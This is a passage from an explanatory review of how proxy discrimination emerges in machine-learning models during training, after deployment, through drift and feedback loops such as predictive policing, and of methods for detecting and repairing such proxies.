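Their experiments are consistent with the theorem. They trained a standard image network on Waterbirds and recorded its response to whole pictures, to birds alone and to backgrounds alone. The response to backgrounds settled much sooner. They then built a de-biasing method on this difference. It trains one model to exaggerate whatever is easy to learn early, and a second to concentrate on what the first misses. For each picture, the method averages each model's error over all of training, as a rough measure of how far a network would have to memorise that picture. It then uses the two averages to select a tenth of the data.

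Ordinary training on that tenth raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of Waterbirds pictures from 81% to 92%, and in a similar test with coloured digits from 57% to 83%. The groups in these tests are combinations such as waterbirds on land, not demographic groups. The method also depends on the spurious feature being easy to learn, so it would probably miss a proxy that took longer to learn than the genuine features.

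#### When one pattern holds back another

Learning one pattern early can delay learning another. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a network whose inputs are rows of entries, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, the same rule as in the earlier example of two coins. A third entry agrees with the label in most cases, and the remaining entries are noise.

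The third entry is correlated with the label, so training strengthens the network's response to it from the first steps. Neither of the first two entries is correlated with the label on its own, so training strengthens the response to their combination only slightly at first. Both responses grow exponentially at similar rates, but the response to the third entry has a head start that increases with the square root of the number of entries and is about tenfold for a row of 100.

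The proxy's head start then suppresses learning of the true rule. Once the network is confidently right about all the cases in which the third entry agrees with the label, these cases produce almost no error, so little remains to drive further learning. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if the exceptions, where the two disagree, are rare enough, a large network approaches 100% accuracy on the ordinary cases and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even when the network has enough examples that it would learn the true rule if the third entry were pure noise.

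With more exceptions, the true rule can arrive late. In simulations with ten neurons, the response to the third entry first grew and then shrank, and around step 500 several neurons picked up the true rule. Other neurons kept the spurious feature. In a simplified calculation for a single neuron, the true rule grows at the rate

R = 2q(1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/q)

where q is the share of exceptions. The rate is 0.40 when 10% of cases are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so the rule takes more than four times as long to appear in the second case.

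In this experiment, the designers want the network to learn the complicated rule, and the simple feature is spurious. The arithmetic does not depend on which rule the designers want. If income is simple and useful, and the proxy is a combination like northern drivers and southern cooks, the same dynamics suggest that the network would learn income first and the proxy late, or never if income already explained nearly every case. They also suggest that banning a simple feature could make a complicated proxy appear earlier, because the error that the feature used to remove would remain and could drive the network to learn the proxy. LaBonte and Muthukumar did not test either situation, and in their data the complicated rule predicts the label perfectly, whereas no proxy for ethnicity would predict default perfectly.

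The evidence for early learning therefore offers limited reassurance about emergent proxies. Most of these tests use one easy spurious feature that matches the label about 95% of the time, whereas an emergent proxy is more likely to be weak, rare or a combination of features. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) explicitly limits much of its analysis to shortcuts that typically emerge early, so that analysis does not rule out others that emerge later.

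### Patterns that a model learns and then drops

An early check can miss a late proxy. It can also raise a false alarm, and whether it does may depend on the training method. Vasudeva and colleagues compared two common methods, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam. SGD estimates each step from a small random batch of cases. Adam does this too, but it also adjusts the step for each weight, taking relatively larger steps where recent slopes have been small.

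In one experiment, a small network learned to label rows of 50 plus and minus ones. Eight entries determined the label through a complicated rule, and one spurious entry matched the label 90% of the time. The network learned to use the spurious entry early, whether it was trained with Adam or SGD. With Adam it soon stopped using that entry and learned the rule, while with SGD it gradually learned some of the rule but kept using the spurious entry.

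To measure this, Vasudeva and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network to recover the spurious entry or the rule, and calculated the correlation between the result and the real thing. These are the averages over five runs at the end of training:

| Starting weights and method | Spurious entry | True rule | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, SGD | 0.81 | 0.51 | 89.5% |
| Normal, Adam | 0.20 | 0.95 | 99.2% |
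| Uniform, SGD | 0.49 | 0.75 | 95.5% |
| Uniform, Adam | 0.31 | 0.94 | 99.0% |

With normally distributed starting weights, SGD did about as well as a model that copied the spurious entry. The difference between the methods was much smaller with uniformly distributed starting weights, the default in a popular software package. The correlations also measure what someone could recover from inside the network, which is closer to proxy capacity than to proxy use. However, the accuracy figures suggest that capacity and use changed together here.

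Training with Adam instead of SGD might make some slow proxies appear earlier. In the simplified version of Adam that Vasudeva and colleagues analyse, every weight moves by the same amount at each step, however steep the slope. If the lender's regression used this version and the final weights on the account and income were equal, both weights would reach their final values at the same time. A check run too early to detect the proxy under SGD might then detect it.

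Vasudeva and colleagues also tested real data with demographic content, but they report only the accuracy of selected models for these data, not how it changed during training. In CelebA, where gender was spuriously correlated with blonde hair, accuracy in the worst-served group was about 68% with both SGD and Adam. In a dataset of online comments, where mentions of race, gender or religion were spuriously correlated with toxicity, accuracy in the worst-served group was 44% with SGD and 70% with Adam.

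*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) found that training with larger steps made networks rely less on spurious features in a range of artificial and more natural data sets. Changing the training settings may therefore change which patterns a model uses, as well as how soon it learns them.

The disadvantaged group can also change during training. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) solves the equations for a linear classifier trained on two groups that need slightly different rules. The solution contains terms of the same exponential form as the lender's weights, each with its own rate. In one example, the classifier's response to a spurious feature settles about 160 times faster than its response to the true rule, and the classifier later relies less on the spurious feature.

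In the general case, the classifier first favours the group that is larger and has the more one-sided labels, then the group whose features vary more, and finally the group with the better combination of size and variation. The group with the higher error can therefore change twice. Jain and colleagues reproduced one such change with a network trained to detect whether handwritten digits had been rotated, using the digits 0 to 4 as one group and 5 to 9 as the other. The network did better at first on a small group with high-contrast images, and later on the larger group. These groups are artificial, but the result suggests that an early checkpoint may be misleading even about which group a model disadvantages.

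### Fairness from one checkpoint to the next

In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) followed real protected attributes through training. They trained small networks to predict income and employment from American survey data, and to detect smiling in photos from CelebA. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they measured the gap between men and women in true and false positive rates. Overall performance had settled by epoch 100, but the gap kept changing, often by a lot from one epoch to the next.

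The main cause was the order of the training data. Across 50 networks trained on the income data in the same order but with different starting weights, the gaps rose and fell almost together, with an average correlation of 0.94. When the starting weights were fixed and the order varied, the correlation was 0.04. High-earning women were the smallest group in the income data, and the network's predictions for them changed almost twice as often as for any other group.

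The most recent batches had the greatest influence. When Ganesh and colleagues took trained networks with different histories and trained them further on the same sequence of batches, the gaps soon became similar. They could also control the gap with one extra epoch. Ending it with equal numbers of high- and low-earning women reduced the gap about as well as established methods for improving fairness. The gap widened when the epoch ended with three low earners for every high earner among the women, though overall performance stayed much the same.

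A disparity that first appears at the last checkpoint may therefore reflect the last thousand batches rather than a new proxy. To tell the difference, an auditor would need to see it persist over several checkpoints. Ganesh and colleagues also found that the gaps over epochs 100 to 300 of a single run had nearly the same distribution as the final gaps of 200 separate runs. For models like these, checking many checkpoints of one run can substitute for training many equally accurate models, and it takes less compute. This may work less well for large language models, which are trained on much of their text only once or a few times. Ganesh and colleagues did not test whether any of the gaps came from proxies.

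In language models, stereotypes seem to form early. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints from several families of models. It measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence, such as one calling Italians lazy, than to a paired sentence calling them diligent. In OLMo 2 1B, a small model, this preference rose most sharply within the first 7% of pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. It then changed little, even during the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

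The timing fits how these models learn, since which words often appear together is among the first things they pick up. At the start of training, a model's preference for a stereotype was unrelated to how often the stereotype's words appeared together in its training text. From step 2,000 onward, the relation was consistently significant in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, another small model.

Yahia and colleagues also compared ten copies of a smaller Pythia model that differed only in their random seed. On one test, the copies' overall scores at the end of training differed by at most 4 points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by as much as 19. An average over many stereotypes could therefore hide a late change in one of them.

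*Fairness Dynamics During Training* (Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues at Apple, 2025) describes the closest case to a proxy appearing late in training. The researchers gave checkpoints of Pythia-6.9b sentences about two people with different occupations, in which a pronoun such as "he" or "she" clearly referred to one of them, and asked whether a given person was male, female or of unspecified gender. For roughly the first 80,000 of 143,000 training steps, the model did about equally well whether the right answer was "male" or "female". After that it became better and more confident when the answer was "male", and the gap between the two widened. Stopping at step 80,000 would have reduced the gap on the researchers' main measure from 0.73 to 0.05, but lowered accuracy on a general language test by 1.7%. An older measure, which counts only how often the model gives the stereotyped answer, barely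 changed.

The study used a single training run, and its five repetitions varied only the order of the possible answers, so the late gap might not appear in a copy trained with another seed. The gap is also a difference in performance between two answers, not a proxy, because the pronoun states the person's gender and the model does not have to infer it from anything else. The same objection applies to Yahia and colleagues' sentence pairs, which name the group. Their early result and the late one from Apple can both be right because the two studies measured different things in models of different sizes.

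Sharma's retinal model comes closer to a proxy, because its scores for healthy eyes correlated more strongly with age after further training. But the scores already correlated somewhat with age before that, and the comparison covers only two points in time.

Researchers could run a more direct test fairly easily on the public checkpoints of Pythia or OLMo 2. They could give every checkpoint Hofmann and colleagues' paired texts in African American and standard English and see when the model begins to judge the writers differently. For a lending model, they could save checkpoints during training and test each one by changing an applicant's postcode and occupation together while keeping income fixed.

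## How can a proxy appear after a system is in use?

A proxy can also form while a system is in use, after tests on training checkpoints have ended. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished "emergent bias", which arises only when real people use the finished system, from bias that comes from society or from technical choices. Emergent bias typically appears some time after the design is complete, because the users, their values or society's knowledge have changed. One of their examples is American educational software that rewards competitive play, which puts students from more cooperative cultures at a disadvantage. Emergent bias is broader than emergent proxies, because the software can disadvantage these students without using anything as a stand-in for their culture.

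A proxy can form after launch because the world changes while the model stays the same, or because somebody updates the model.

### A fixed model in a changing population

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a year and refuses everyone from one postcode, where 100 of the applicants live. Of the 1,000 applicants, 200 belong to a protected group, G. At first, 20 of the 100 applicants in the postcode are in G. Over the next few years, rising rents elsewhere push members of G into the postcode, as in the earlier case of F-67075, and 60 of the 100 are now in G.

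| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in total | 100 | 100 |
| Share of G refused | 20 of 200, or 10% | 60 of 200, or 30% |
| Share of others refused | 80 of 800, or 10% | 40 of 800, or 5% |

The rule and the number of refusals have not changed, but the postcode has become a proxy for membership of G. At first, G made up 20% of applicants both inside and outside the postcode, so an applicant's postcode gave no information about whether they belonged to G. Later, G made up 60% of applicants inside it and about 16% of those outside.

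The change is easy to miss. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) classifies drift by what changes: the features, the target, the size of the protected group, or the relations among them. Here, only the relation between postcode and membership of G has changed. There are still 100 applicants in the postcode and 200 in G, so a lender that monitored each variable separately would not detect this. If people in the postcode default as often as before, the model's accuracy will not change either.

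Drift can produce a disparity even if nobody moves. Suppose that in each of two groups, a model refuses 80% of the people who would default and 10% of those who would repay. If 10% of each group would default, the model refuses 17% of each. Then a factory closes, and the default rate in one group rises to 20%. If the features of defaulters and repayers in each group stay the same, the model now refuses 24% of that group and still 17% of the other. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves more generally that under this kind of drift, equal error rates remain equal, but equal refusal rates may not.

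That guarantee would not help the applicants from the postcode, because the move changed which features correlate with membership of G. If 10% of people default in every part of the city and in both groups, the lender now refuses 30% of the members of G who would have repaid and 5% of the non-members who would have repaid, so the groups' error rates have diverged as well as their refusal rates.

A lender may also have corrected its model for a pattern that has since changed. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) considers a model that engineers made perfectly fair on the training data by giving up some accuracy. If the relation between group membership and the target later changes, the model can become unfair without regaining that accuracy.

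Researchers have measured smaller effects than those in these examples. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), the racial gap in credit approvals varied between about 1 and 3 percentage points across test years. It varied most in a simulated recession, when features related to employment became more important to the predictions. Recalibrating the scores by group reduced the average gap by about 2.6 points without making the model less accurate.

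*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the problem, trained models on real medical records from operations that American veterans' hospitals performed in 2013, then tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The data covered 1,739,666 operations. The models predicted whether a patient would die, return to hospital or develop pneumonia within 30 days, and race was not an input.

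The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and White patients, but the decline was steeper for Black patients, so the racial gap grew. The racial gap showed no such trend in the other two models. The gap in accuracy between women and men grew in all three. A single test at launch is therefore not enough. New proxies may not have caused these changes, though, because gaps in accuracy can also grow when illness or treatment changes more in one group than in another.

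### When somebody updates the model

Retraining can turn an unused feature into a proxy that the model uses. Suppose that 20% of G and 10% of other applicants default, wherever they live, and that the lender replaces its fixed rule with a regression on postcode. At first, the default rate is 12% inside and outside the postcode, so the regression gives the postcode a weight of zero. Once G makes up 60% of the applicants inside, the default rate is 16% inside and 11.6% outside. A regression on the new records adds 4.4 points to the predicted risk of everyone in the postcode. An auditor of the first model would have found neither proxy capacity nor proxy use, but the second model has both.

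New data sources can have the same effect even if the population does not change. In the pool of 400 applicants, postcode and occupation revealed ethnicity only when combined. If a bank launches a model with postcode alone and buys occupation data two years later, the proxy forms when the bank combines the two.

Huang, Nourian and Griest, who all worked at the American credit-scoring company FICO, warn in *Hidden Technical Debts for Fair Machine Learning in Financial Services* (2021) that proxies can leak into a model during retraining. They add that the problem may be hard to trace when the model exchanges data with other programs. Staff can also create a proxy by treating customers differently. The paper cites research that found minority borrowers were more often encouraged to apply for FHA loans, which are government-insured and considered more expensive. The type of loan then carries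 information about race. If loan officers began steering people this way after a model's launch, its next version could learn the pattern.

Huang and colleagues also point out that people often set a model's cut-off by hand, and that it may no longer have the intended effect after the model is updated. For example, the earlier lender with three features refused nobody at a cut-off of 20%, because its highest prediction was 19.85%. If a mild recession adds one percentage point to everyone's risk and the lender updates the model but keeps the cut-off, the highest prediction becomes 20.85%. The lender then refuses 51% of the protected group and 1% of everyone else. The features are as informative about group membership as before, but after the update they affect who is refused.

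Updating can reduce a disparity too. Davis and colleagues compared their original models with versions they recalibrated whenever the predicted risks drifted too far from the actual rates. For readmissions, recalibration returned the accuracy gap between women and men to near its original size. For deaths, it slowed the growth of the gap, and for pneumonia it made no difference. Recalibration did not close the racial gap in the pneumonia model, although accuracy improved for both groups.

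The original pneumonia model's risk estimates had become less reliable for men, which narrowed the gap in reliability between men and women. Recalibration restored the gap because it helped men more, probably because they made up 91% of the patients. None of these updates could have introduced a new proxy, because recalibration only rescales the model's scores and does not change how it combines the features. Full retraining does change this, so the study may understate the effects updates can have.

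#### Continual learning

Some systems learn from successive batches of data without starting over. In *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, Lee, Jung and Moon (2023) tested whether a misleading pattern in one batch affects what a model does with the others. In one experiment, a network learned to sort faces into young and old. The researchers could make most of the old faces in a batch male and most of the young ones female, so that gender predicted age.

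When only the second batch had a misleading pattern, the network also became more biased on the first batch. A test of the original model could not have found this, because the cause was not yet in the data. Methods that adapted quickly to new data were affected most.

A pattern in the first batch could also persist after training on a balanced second batch. Methods designed to preserve old knowledge made this worse because they also preserved the misleading pattern. With ordinary further training, the gender pattern in the faces did not always persist, but colour and watermark patterns in other sets of pictures did. Bias could also accumulate over longer sequences of batches. Lee and colleagues reduced it, with little or no loss of accuracy, by retraining the network's last layer on a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. This requires knowing which pattern to balance.

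#### Fine-tuning a model on its own output

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of data, as with Sharma's retinal model. Language models increasingly train on text that other models wrote, which is a concern.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested an extreme version of this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. They then had it complete the openings of these biographies, trained it on the results, and repeated this process for five rounds. After each round, the model chose each person's profession from two options. The researchers combined the differences between its success with men and with women into a single gap score.

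The score rose from 13.2 before the first round to 20.4 after the fourth, then fell slightly to 19.4. Some of this increase came before the model deteriorated in other ways. After one round, the score had reached 15.8, while accuracy on a test of general knowledge had barely changed, from 42.1% to 42.0%. By the fifth round, accuracy had fallen to 32.1%.

The gap can also shrink again, possibly because the model is getting worse overall. In another version, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples. The gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and fell to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model scored 24.6% on general knowledge, about the same as guessing, so it had probably lost the ability to make many distinctions, including biased ones.

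Proskurina and colleagues also tried restarting each round from the original model. They conclude that this weakens the effect, but their results are mixed. Restarting lowered the highest gap from 20.4 to 18.3 when the model completed openings, but raised it from 18.8 to 19.7 when the model wrote whole biographies. Biographies usually contain names and pronouns, so these gaps need not involve a proxy. But retraining could also strengthen the link between a profession and a proxy, such as a dialect or a hobby, in the same way.

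### Feedback loops

In the experiment with biographies, the model's output became its next training data. Many deployed systems have a less direct feedback loop, in which their decisions affect what data people collect next. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of a speech-recognition product that works badly for non-native speakers. Some of them stop using it, so new recordings come mostly from native speakers, and the next version may be even worse for non-native speakers.

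Lenders face a similar problem because they see repayment only from the people they approve. If a lender refuses everyone from a postcode, its next data set will contain no borrowers from there, so retraining cannot show that the refusals were a mistake. Lenders often fill the gap by estimating whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Huang and colleagues warn that this can magnify existing bias. If approved Black borrowers defaulted more often because they had been charged predatory prices, the estimates would make rejected Black applicants look riskier too.

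#### The urn model of predictive policing

The best-known formal result about such loops comes from *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), which uses an urn of coloured balls to model software that decides where to send police based on crime records. A town has two areas, A and B, and one police officer. Each ball represents a recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The officer discovers a crime with probability λ_A on a visit to A and λ_B on a visit to B.

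Suppose first that the two probabilities are equal. The officer should then divide the visits evenly, but the urn's long-run share of red balls is random and depends on the starting numbers. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. Early draws have a lasting influence because the officer learns nothing about the area they don't visit.

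Now suppose that the probability is 10% in A and 11% in B. If the urn contains n_A red and n_B black balls, the chance that the next added ball is black is

n_B λ_B / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

B has 11/21 (52.4%) of the crime, so it should get 52.4% of the visits. But when 52.4% of the balls are black, the chance that the next one added is black is 54.8%, because B has more visits and more crime per visit. New balls therefore push the share of black balls above the correct value. At every higher share, new balls push it up further, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the officer goes only to B.

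But if the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, B's share takes nearly 8,000 years of daily visits to reach two thirds on its average path. The loop is much faster when crime rates differ more, when officers discover more crimes per day, or when the software discards old records, so that each new one counts for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated all three conditions using estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. They compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents. One should have received 56.7% of the police, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving all of them.

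#### How much reports from residents help

Police also learn about crime from residents, who can call from areas without a patrol. Ensign and colleagues add these reports to the urn and find that the share of visits to A settles at

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √( ((1 + κ)/2)² − λ*κ )

Here λ* is A's true share of the crime, assuming B has more. The number κ is the total weight of the reports from both areas divided by the weighted difference between the areas' rates of discovered crime. As reports count for more relative to discoveries, κ grows and x moves closer to λ*.

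Ensign and colleagues emphasise that reports do not remove the error, but by their formula it can be modest. If reports and discoveries are weighted equally, the area of Oakland that should get 56.7% of the police would get about 60%, compared with 100% if only discoveries are used. The 60% figure generously assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere.

Ensign and colleagues also found a correction that removes the loop in their model. If the officer spends 90% of days in A, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. The chance of recording a crime is then 0.9 × λ_A × 0.1 in A and 0.1 × λ_B × 0.9 in B, so the records grow in proportion to the true rates. The correction also appeared to work in simulations of PredPol, a commercial program, without changing the program. The correction may fail if police or residents notice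 crime more readily in some areas than in others.

The urn contains no information about race, but in a segregated city an area is already a proxy for race, and the loop makes decisions depend more on area. The loop can also create a proxy in another system. Suppose two areas have equal populations and people in both offend equally often, but one area gets 90% of the patrols. About 90% of discovered offences will be in that area, so an arrest record becomes strong evidence of where someone lives, and therefore of their race. An employer's model that uses arrest records could then acquire a proxy for race because police patrols changed.

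#### Loops in a whole city

A loop may not grow steadily in a more realistic model. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore using the city's crime records. The study compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, an older approach that maps where past crimes were concentrated. It tested each method in eight settings, which differed in the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported crimes. The table gives the number of settings in which each kind of inequality grew over time.

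| Method | Police numbers between neighbourhoods | Police share between Black and White neighbourhoods | Police relative to crime between Black and White neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PredPol | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Hot spots, last month's records | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Hot spots, at least a year's records | 3 | 2 | 6 |

PredPol concentrated police in fewer neighbourhoods in every setting, as one would expect from the urn model, but the racial gap often narrowed. Police shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol used only aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes.

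Where the gap narrowed, police were shifting towards the group that had fewer police at the start, so the gap might have reached zero and then widened in the other direction. Semsar and colleagues conclude that amplification can subside for a while and then return as the pattern of reported crime changes. PredPol had the smallest average racial gap in most settings, although its bias tended to grow faster. The simulation counts recorded crimes as all crimes and leaves out any deterrent effect of police, so its results are better evidence about how feedback loops behave than about Baltimore.

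#### When decisions change the outcome

Some decisions change the outcome that a model predicts. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients in each of two groups as likely to return within a month, and 50 in each group would return without help. Nurses visit everyone the model flagged. The visits prevent 40 returns in the first group but 10 in the second, perhaps because more people in the second live in damp housing. The flags are the same as before, but they now look correct for 10 patients in the first group and 40 in the second.

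*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that this kind of change can make error rates unequal but leave the share of people flagged in each group the same. When the factory closed, by contrast, error rates stayed equal and refusal rates diverged. An auditor who checks only one of these measures will miss some changes, and may also blame a proxy for a gap caused by the treatment.

If the hospital retrains its model on the new records, a real proxy may appear. Among the flagged patients, 10% of the first group and 40% of the second now return, so group membership helps predict who will return. Because of omitted-variable bias, any feature that reveals the group will now tend to gain weight. The new model would rate the first group as being at lower risk of returning, and the nurses might stop visiting the patients they had helped most.

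Repeated retraining can settle on a model that remains the best one for the population its own decisions produce. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a stable model can still push groups apart and make larger errors for one of them. Common fairness corrections may fail to fix these problems and may even prevent retraining from settling. The paper proposes other corrections that can achieve both stability and fairness, which suggests that engineers can avoid a disparity if they account for the model's effect on the population when they retrain.

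## Can emergent proxies be detected and removed?

Researchers can look for proxies in the features, inside a finished model, or in its individual decisions. They can also change the training procedure so that the model gains less from using a proxy. Nearly all of these methods need data on the protected attribute A, at least for some people.

| Method | Needs data on A? | Covers combinations of features? | Cost in accuracy |
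|---|---|---|---|
| Test single features, then remove or adjust them | To test and adjust, not to decide | No | Depends on how useful the feature was |
| Search a model for proxies and repair it | To search | Some | Depends on the proxy's influence |
| Explain individual decisions | Needs known links between A and the features | Yes, if the link has no exceptions | None, as it only diagnoses |
| Train against an adversary | To train | Yes, if the adversary can find them | Can be large |
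| Include A in training, then average it out | To train, at least for some people | Yes, with enough varied data | Loses whatever A itself added |

A test cannot find a proxy that has not formed yet, so somebody has to repeat it.

### Testing the features

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* proposes a test that divides a feature's values into ranges, such as tenths of the applicants, and finds the range in which the protected group's share is highest. It flags the feature if that share is at least

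T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of all applicants and B is the strength of evidence that the user requires. With B = 19, values in the range must be 19 times as common among members of the group as among other people. The threshold is then 95% for a group that makes up half of the applicants and 37% for a group that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would be much harder to reach for the smaller group, because the values would have to be about 614 times as common among its members.

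The paper compares this test with five common measures of association, using 10,000 artificial records in which the protected group makes up 20%. In these results, each feature's most revealing values were 40 times as common inside the group as outside it, and the threshold was 83%:

| How the feature reveals the group | Highest group share found | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's share rises steadily with the feature | 89% | 0.62 | 0.94 |
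| The group is concentrated in one middle range | 86% | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| One rare value reveals the group | 85% | 0.18 | 0.51 |

The test flagged all three. Correlation almost completely missed the middle range because it measures only whether two quantities rise or fall together.

In the Adult census data, the test with B = 19 also flagged the Dominican Republic as a country of origin that indicates the racial category "Other", although about 80% of people from there belonged to different categories. Because "Other" made up only 0.8% of the sample, a 14% share among people from a country was enough for the test to flag it.

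The test can miss a combination of features. The lender in the earlier example has three features that each match A for 80% of people. Each feature alone provides evidence of strength 4 and would pass the test, but together they can provide evidence of strength 64. The paper acknowledges this limit and suggests that lenders also monitor differences in outcomes. Its author works for Upstart, an online lending marketplace that funded the research and has patents pending on the methods.

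#### Removing or adjusting a feature

Lenders usually remove a feature once they identify it as a proxy. The paper suggests adjusting it instead. For example, a very long credit history reveals that an applicant is old, so a lender could cap the recorded length. The capped feature would still distinguish short histories from moderately long ones.

The general method trains a second model to calculate a correction from the applicant's other features, and adds this correction to the proxy. Training tries to minimise

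(highest group share)² + λ × (average squared correction)

where a larger λ keeps the adjusted feature closer to the original. The training needs data on A, but the lender can calculate the correction for a new applicant without it.

The paper applies this to a model that predicts whether Californians earn more than $50,000. With B = 3, the test flagged education as a proxy for the category "some other race alone". That category was 12% of the sample but at least 29% of people without a high-school diploma. With B = 19, the threshold would have been 72%, and education would have passed. Removing education lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One adjusted version cut the highest group share to 16% and kept about 77% of the accuracy that removal would have lost.

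However, the adjustment does not reduce the information the features contain together. The deployed model receives the adjusted feature and all the features that determine the correction, so a sufficiently flexible model could learn to subtract the correction and recover the original. Some of the accuracy the method preserves may therefore come from the same proxy in a less obvious form.

### Searching inside the model

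An analyst can check a regression for proxies with the omitted-variable test, which involves adding the protected attribute A and seeing whether the other weights change. New York's financial regulator requires insurers to show that their features do not act as unlawful proxies, and *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) interprets this as a call for such a test. The test covers several features at once, but it covers a combination of features, such as northern drivers, only if the analyst adds that combination to the regression.

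*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* describes a more general search that treats a model as a program and examines the steps by which it reaches an answer. A step counts as a proxy if it is associated with A and influences the output. For a step S, the paper measures association by

ε = 1 − (H(S | A) + H(A | S)) / H(S, A)

where H is a measure of uncertainty. H(S | A), for example, is the uncertainty about S that remains once A is known. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and requires prediction in both directions. A full postcode scores less than 1 even if it reveals race perfectly, because race does not reveal the postcode. A step that sorts postcodes into mostly Black and mostly white ones can score 1.

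To measure influence, the search replaces one person's value of S with that of another person chosen at random. The influence δ is the chance that this changes the decision. Suppose a decision tree rejects northern drivers and southern cooks in the earlier pool of 400 applicants. Neither region nor occupation alone is associated with ethnicity, but the tree's output matches it exactly, so ε = 1. Replacing one applicant's output with another's changes the decision half the time, so δ = 0.5. The search would find this proxy, which a test of single features would miss.

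The search can also find a proxy that somebody has hidden. The paper describes a hypothetical bank that favours mostly white postcodes but also offers loans to people who show little interest in borrowing and would probably decline. The extra offers remove the association between offers and race, but the program still contains a step that sorts postcodes by race.

#### Repairing the model

The algorithm examines every step and lists those whose association and influence both exceed chosen thresholds. A person then decides which are acceptable. To repair an unacceptable step, the algorithm tries replacing it, or a nearby step, with a constant. It keeps the most accurate version in which the proxy falls below one of the thresholds, and repeats the process until no unacceptable proxies remain.

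Datta and colleagues tried this on a decision tree that predicts income, trained on the Adult data without gender. The tree's first split used relationship status, which Weerts and colleagues also found to be a proxy for gender in these data. The algorithm kept this split but replaced a later split on education with a constant. This reduced the influence of relationship status and weakened the link between gender and the tree's output.

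Repair usually loses some accuracy, though a simpler tree is occasionally more accurate on new data. Removing a feature and retraining can be less effective than repair. In a related experiment, the same team dropped relationship status because it revealed whether people were married. The retrained tree combined age, sex and investment losses into a new proxy for marital status.

The algorithm finds every proxy of the kind it looks for, but it can miss one made up of many weak steps in different parts of a program. The number of steps and combinations to check can also grow exponentially. Datta and colleagues had not extended the method to deep neural networks, which would be enormous when represented as programs.

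#### Linear regression

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, developed a much faster search for models that add up weighted features. If the model is Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ, they count as a component any sum

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with each α between 0 and 1

A component can therefore include all, part or none of each feature's contribution. Its association with A is the squared correlation between the two, and its influence is Var(P) / Var(Ŷ). The goal is to find the most influential component whose association exceeds a chosen level. Finding it exactly can be difficult, but an approximate search took less than a second in their experiments. The approximate search never misses a proxy above the thresholds, but it can raise false alarms because it overestimates influence. In one of their tests, it typically did so by a factor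 of three to four.

One of their models used 90 features to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities. The protected attribute was the difference between the percentages of Black and white residents. The single feature most associated with this attribute had an association score of 0.73, while a combination of 58 features scored 0.85 and had an influence of 0.34. This is direct evidence that a combination of features in a trained model can be a stronger proxy than any single feature in it, although the data describe communities, not individuals.

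The search can be too strict, because it can count a component as a strong proxy even when other features cancel most of its effect. Another component in the crime model had an influence of 14.5, meaning it varied far more than the model's output, because of this kind of cancellation. Under this definition, a model that adds 5 points for one feature and subtracts 5 for a near-copy might contain two strong proxies, yet score almost everyone as if it used neither feature.

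Yeom and colleagues' method also lets an analyst exempt a feature that has a good justification. In their imitation of a model that Chicago police used to estimate people's risk of being involved in a shooting, the proxies for race were weak, and exempting gang membership removed the strongest of them. In the crime model, by contrast, exempting one feature made little difference because related features formed proxies that were nearly as strong.

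#### Explaining a single decision

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) describes a way to check whether a proxy affected one person's case. The method explains the decision by looking for a smallest set of facts about the person that guarantees it, whatever the person's other features. If everyone who could fit those facts has the same protected attribute, the explanation contains a proxy.

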